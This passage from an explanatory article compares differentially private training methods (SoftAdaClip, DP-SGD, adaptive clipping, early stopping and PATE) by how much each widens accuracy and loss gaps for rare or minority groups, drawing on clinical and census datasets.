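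The smooth version shortens long gradients almost exactly as ordinary clipping does, so it does little for a rare group whose gradients are far longer than the bound. The paper's own example of the problem is two gradients of lengths 20 and 1,000, which ordinary clipping shortens to the same length. With C = 1, the smooth version shortens them to 0.999 and 1.000.

The paper reports tests on two clinical datasets and one census dataset at ε = 8, with five runs each:

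- MIMIC-III discharge notes, from which a clinical language model predicts the length of a hospital stay. Only its final layer was trained.
- eICU, with records of about 23,600 intensive-care stays in US hospitals, half of which ended in death. The task is to predict death.
- Adult, with a small network and a more complex one.

The researchers averaged the gaps in loss between men and women and between younger and older people. For MIMIC-III, they also included the gap between white and non-white patients. The table shows the percentage by which SoftAdaClip changed the overall test loss and this average gap.

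| Data | Clipping bound | Loss, against DP-SGD | Gap, against DP-SGD | Loss, against adaptive clipping | Gap, against adaptive clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eICU | 0.1 | −48 | −53 | −47 | −48 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.1 | −31 | −25 | −2 | −13 |
| Adult, complex network | 0.1 | −36 | −38 | −24 | −26 |
| Adult, small network | 0.1 | +31 | +12 | +42 | +10 |
| Adult, small network | 0.05 | −62 | −78 | −1 | −8 |
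| Adult, small network | 0.01 | −71 | −87 | −1 | −17 |

The paper's headline reduction of 87 per cent is relative to a DP-SGD network that had barely learned the task. Its accuracy was 63 per cent, and it identified almost nobody with a high income. Relative to adaptive clipping, which worked at the same bound, the reduction was 17 per cent.

On the clinical data, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to the total loss. On eICU, the difference between younger and older patients was about a fifth of the average loss under both DP-SGD and SoftAdaClip. Accuracy fell slightly, from 78.4 to 77.9 per cent, even though the loss was lower. On MIMIC-III, the gaps by sex and ethnicity narrowed, but the gap by age widened a little. Accuracy rose from 67.0 to 73.6 per cent, although plain adaptive clipping reached 74.2.

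The private methods shared the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs on each dataset, and DP-SGD's clipping bound never exceeded 0.1. This treats the methods alike but doesn't give each its best settings. When the researchers tested the smooth curve with a fixed bound, it narrowed the gap in only 6 of 13 comparisons with DP-SGD, so most of the benefit probably came from adapting the bound.

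The paper also compares its results on Adult with those of DPSGD-Global-Adapt. SoftAdaClip had a smaller gap in loss between the sexes (0.17 against 0.21), but its loss was higher for both women (0.36 against 0.18) and men (0.53 against 0.39).

### Stopping training early

Stopping training earlier means less added noise and a smaller ε. In 2021 Tao Zhang and colleagues proposed choosing the stopping point to balance accuracy, fairness and privacy. Demelius and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it needs a public validation set, meaning separate public examples used to check the model during training. A hospital could use private records for these checks instead, but it would have to count the resulting privacy leakage in ε, as with tuning.

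Early stopping does not need group labels in the training data, but anyone who wants to monitor a gap between groups still needs them in the validation set. It may also hurt rare groups, because networks often learn them last, as the slow progress on the 8s in the 2019 digit experiment suggests.

### Teachers that vote

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, avoids gradient clipping altogether. It works in four steps:

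1. Split the private data into separate parts and train a "teacher" model on each part without adding noise.
2. Show the teachers unlabelled public examples and let each teacher vote on the label.
3. Add noise to the vote counts and give each example the label with the most votes.
4. Train a "student" model on the public examples with these labels, and release only the student.

Each private record belongs to only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote on each example. Noise added to the vote counts can hide that change. The privacy loss depends on the number of votes, not on how long the teachers or the student train.

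Because the teachers use ordinary training, a rare group's large gradients can still make up for its small number of examples. But splitting the data leaves each teacher with even fewer of those examples. If 250 teachers share 500 images of the digit 8, each receives two on average, and too few teachers may learn to recognize the digit for it to win the vote.

In *DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy?* (2021), Uniyal and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, after making some classes rare. They report that PATE also reduced accuracy more on rare classes than on common ones, but much less severely than DP-SGD did.

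The comparison favours PATE in one respect, because PATE uses public examples and standard DP-SGD does not. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) removes this difference by pre-training the DP-SGD network on PATE's public examples. Both methods in that study also let people choose their own privacy budgets. DP-SGD reached about 75 per cent accuracy on SVHN, compared with 63 to 66 per cent for PATE, while PATE was about 1 point better on MNIST. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether PATE would keep its advantage for rare classes if both methods had the same public data.

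*DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on GANs?* (2021) trained image-generating models on unbalanced MNIST and also found much smaller differences between classes with PATE than with DP-SGD. But as privacy became stricter, the PATE model made the imbalance in class sizes worse, while the DP-SGD model generated more equal numbers of each digit.
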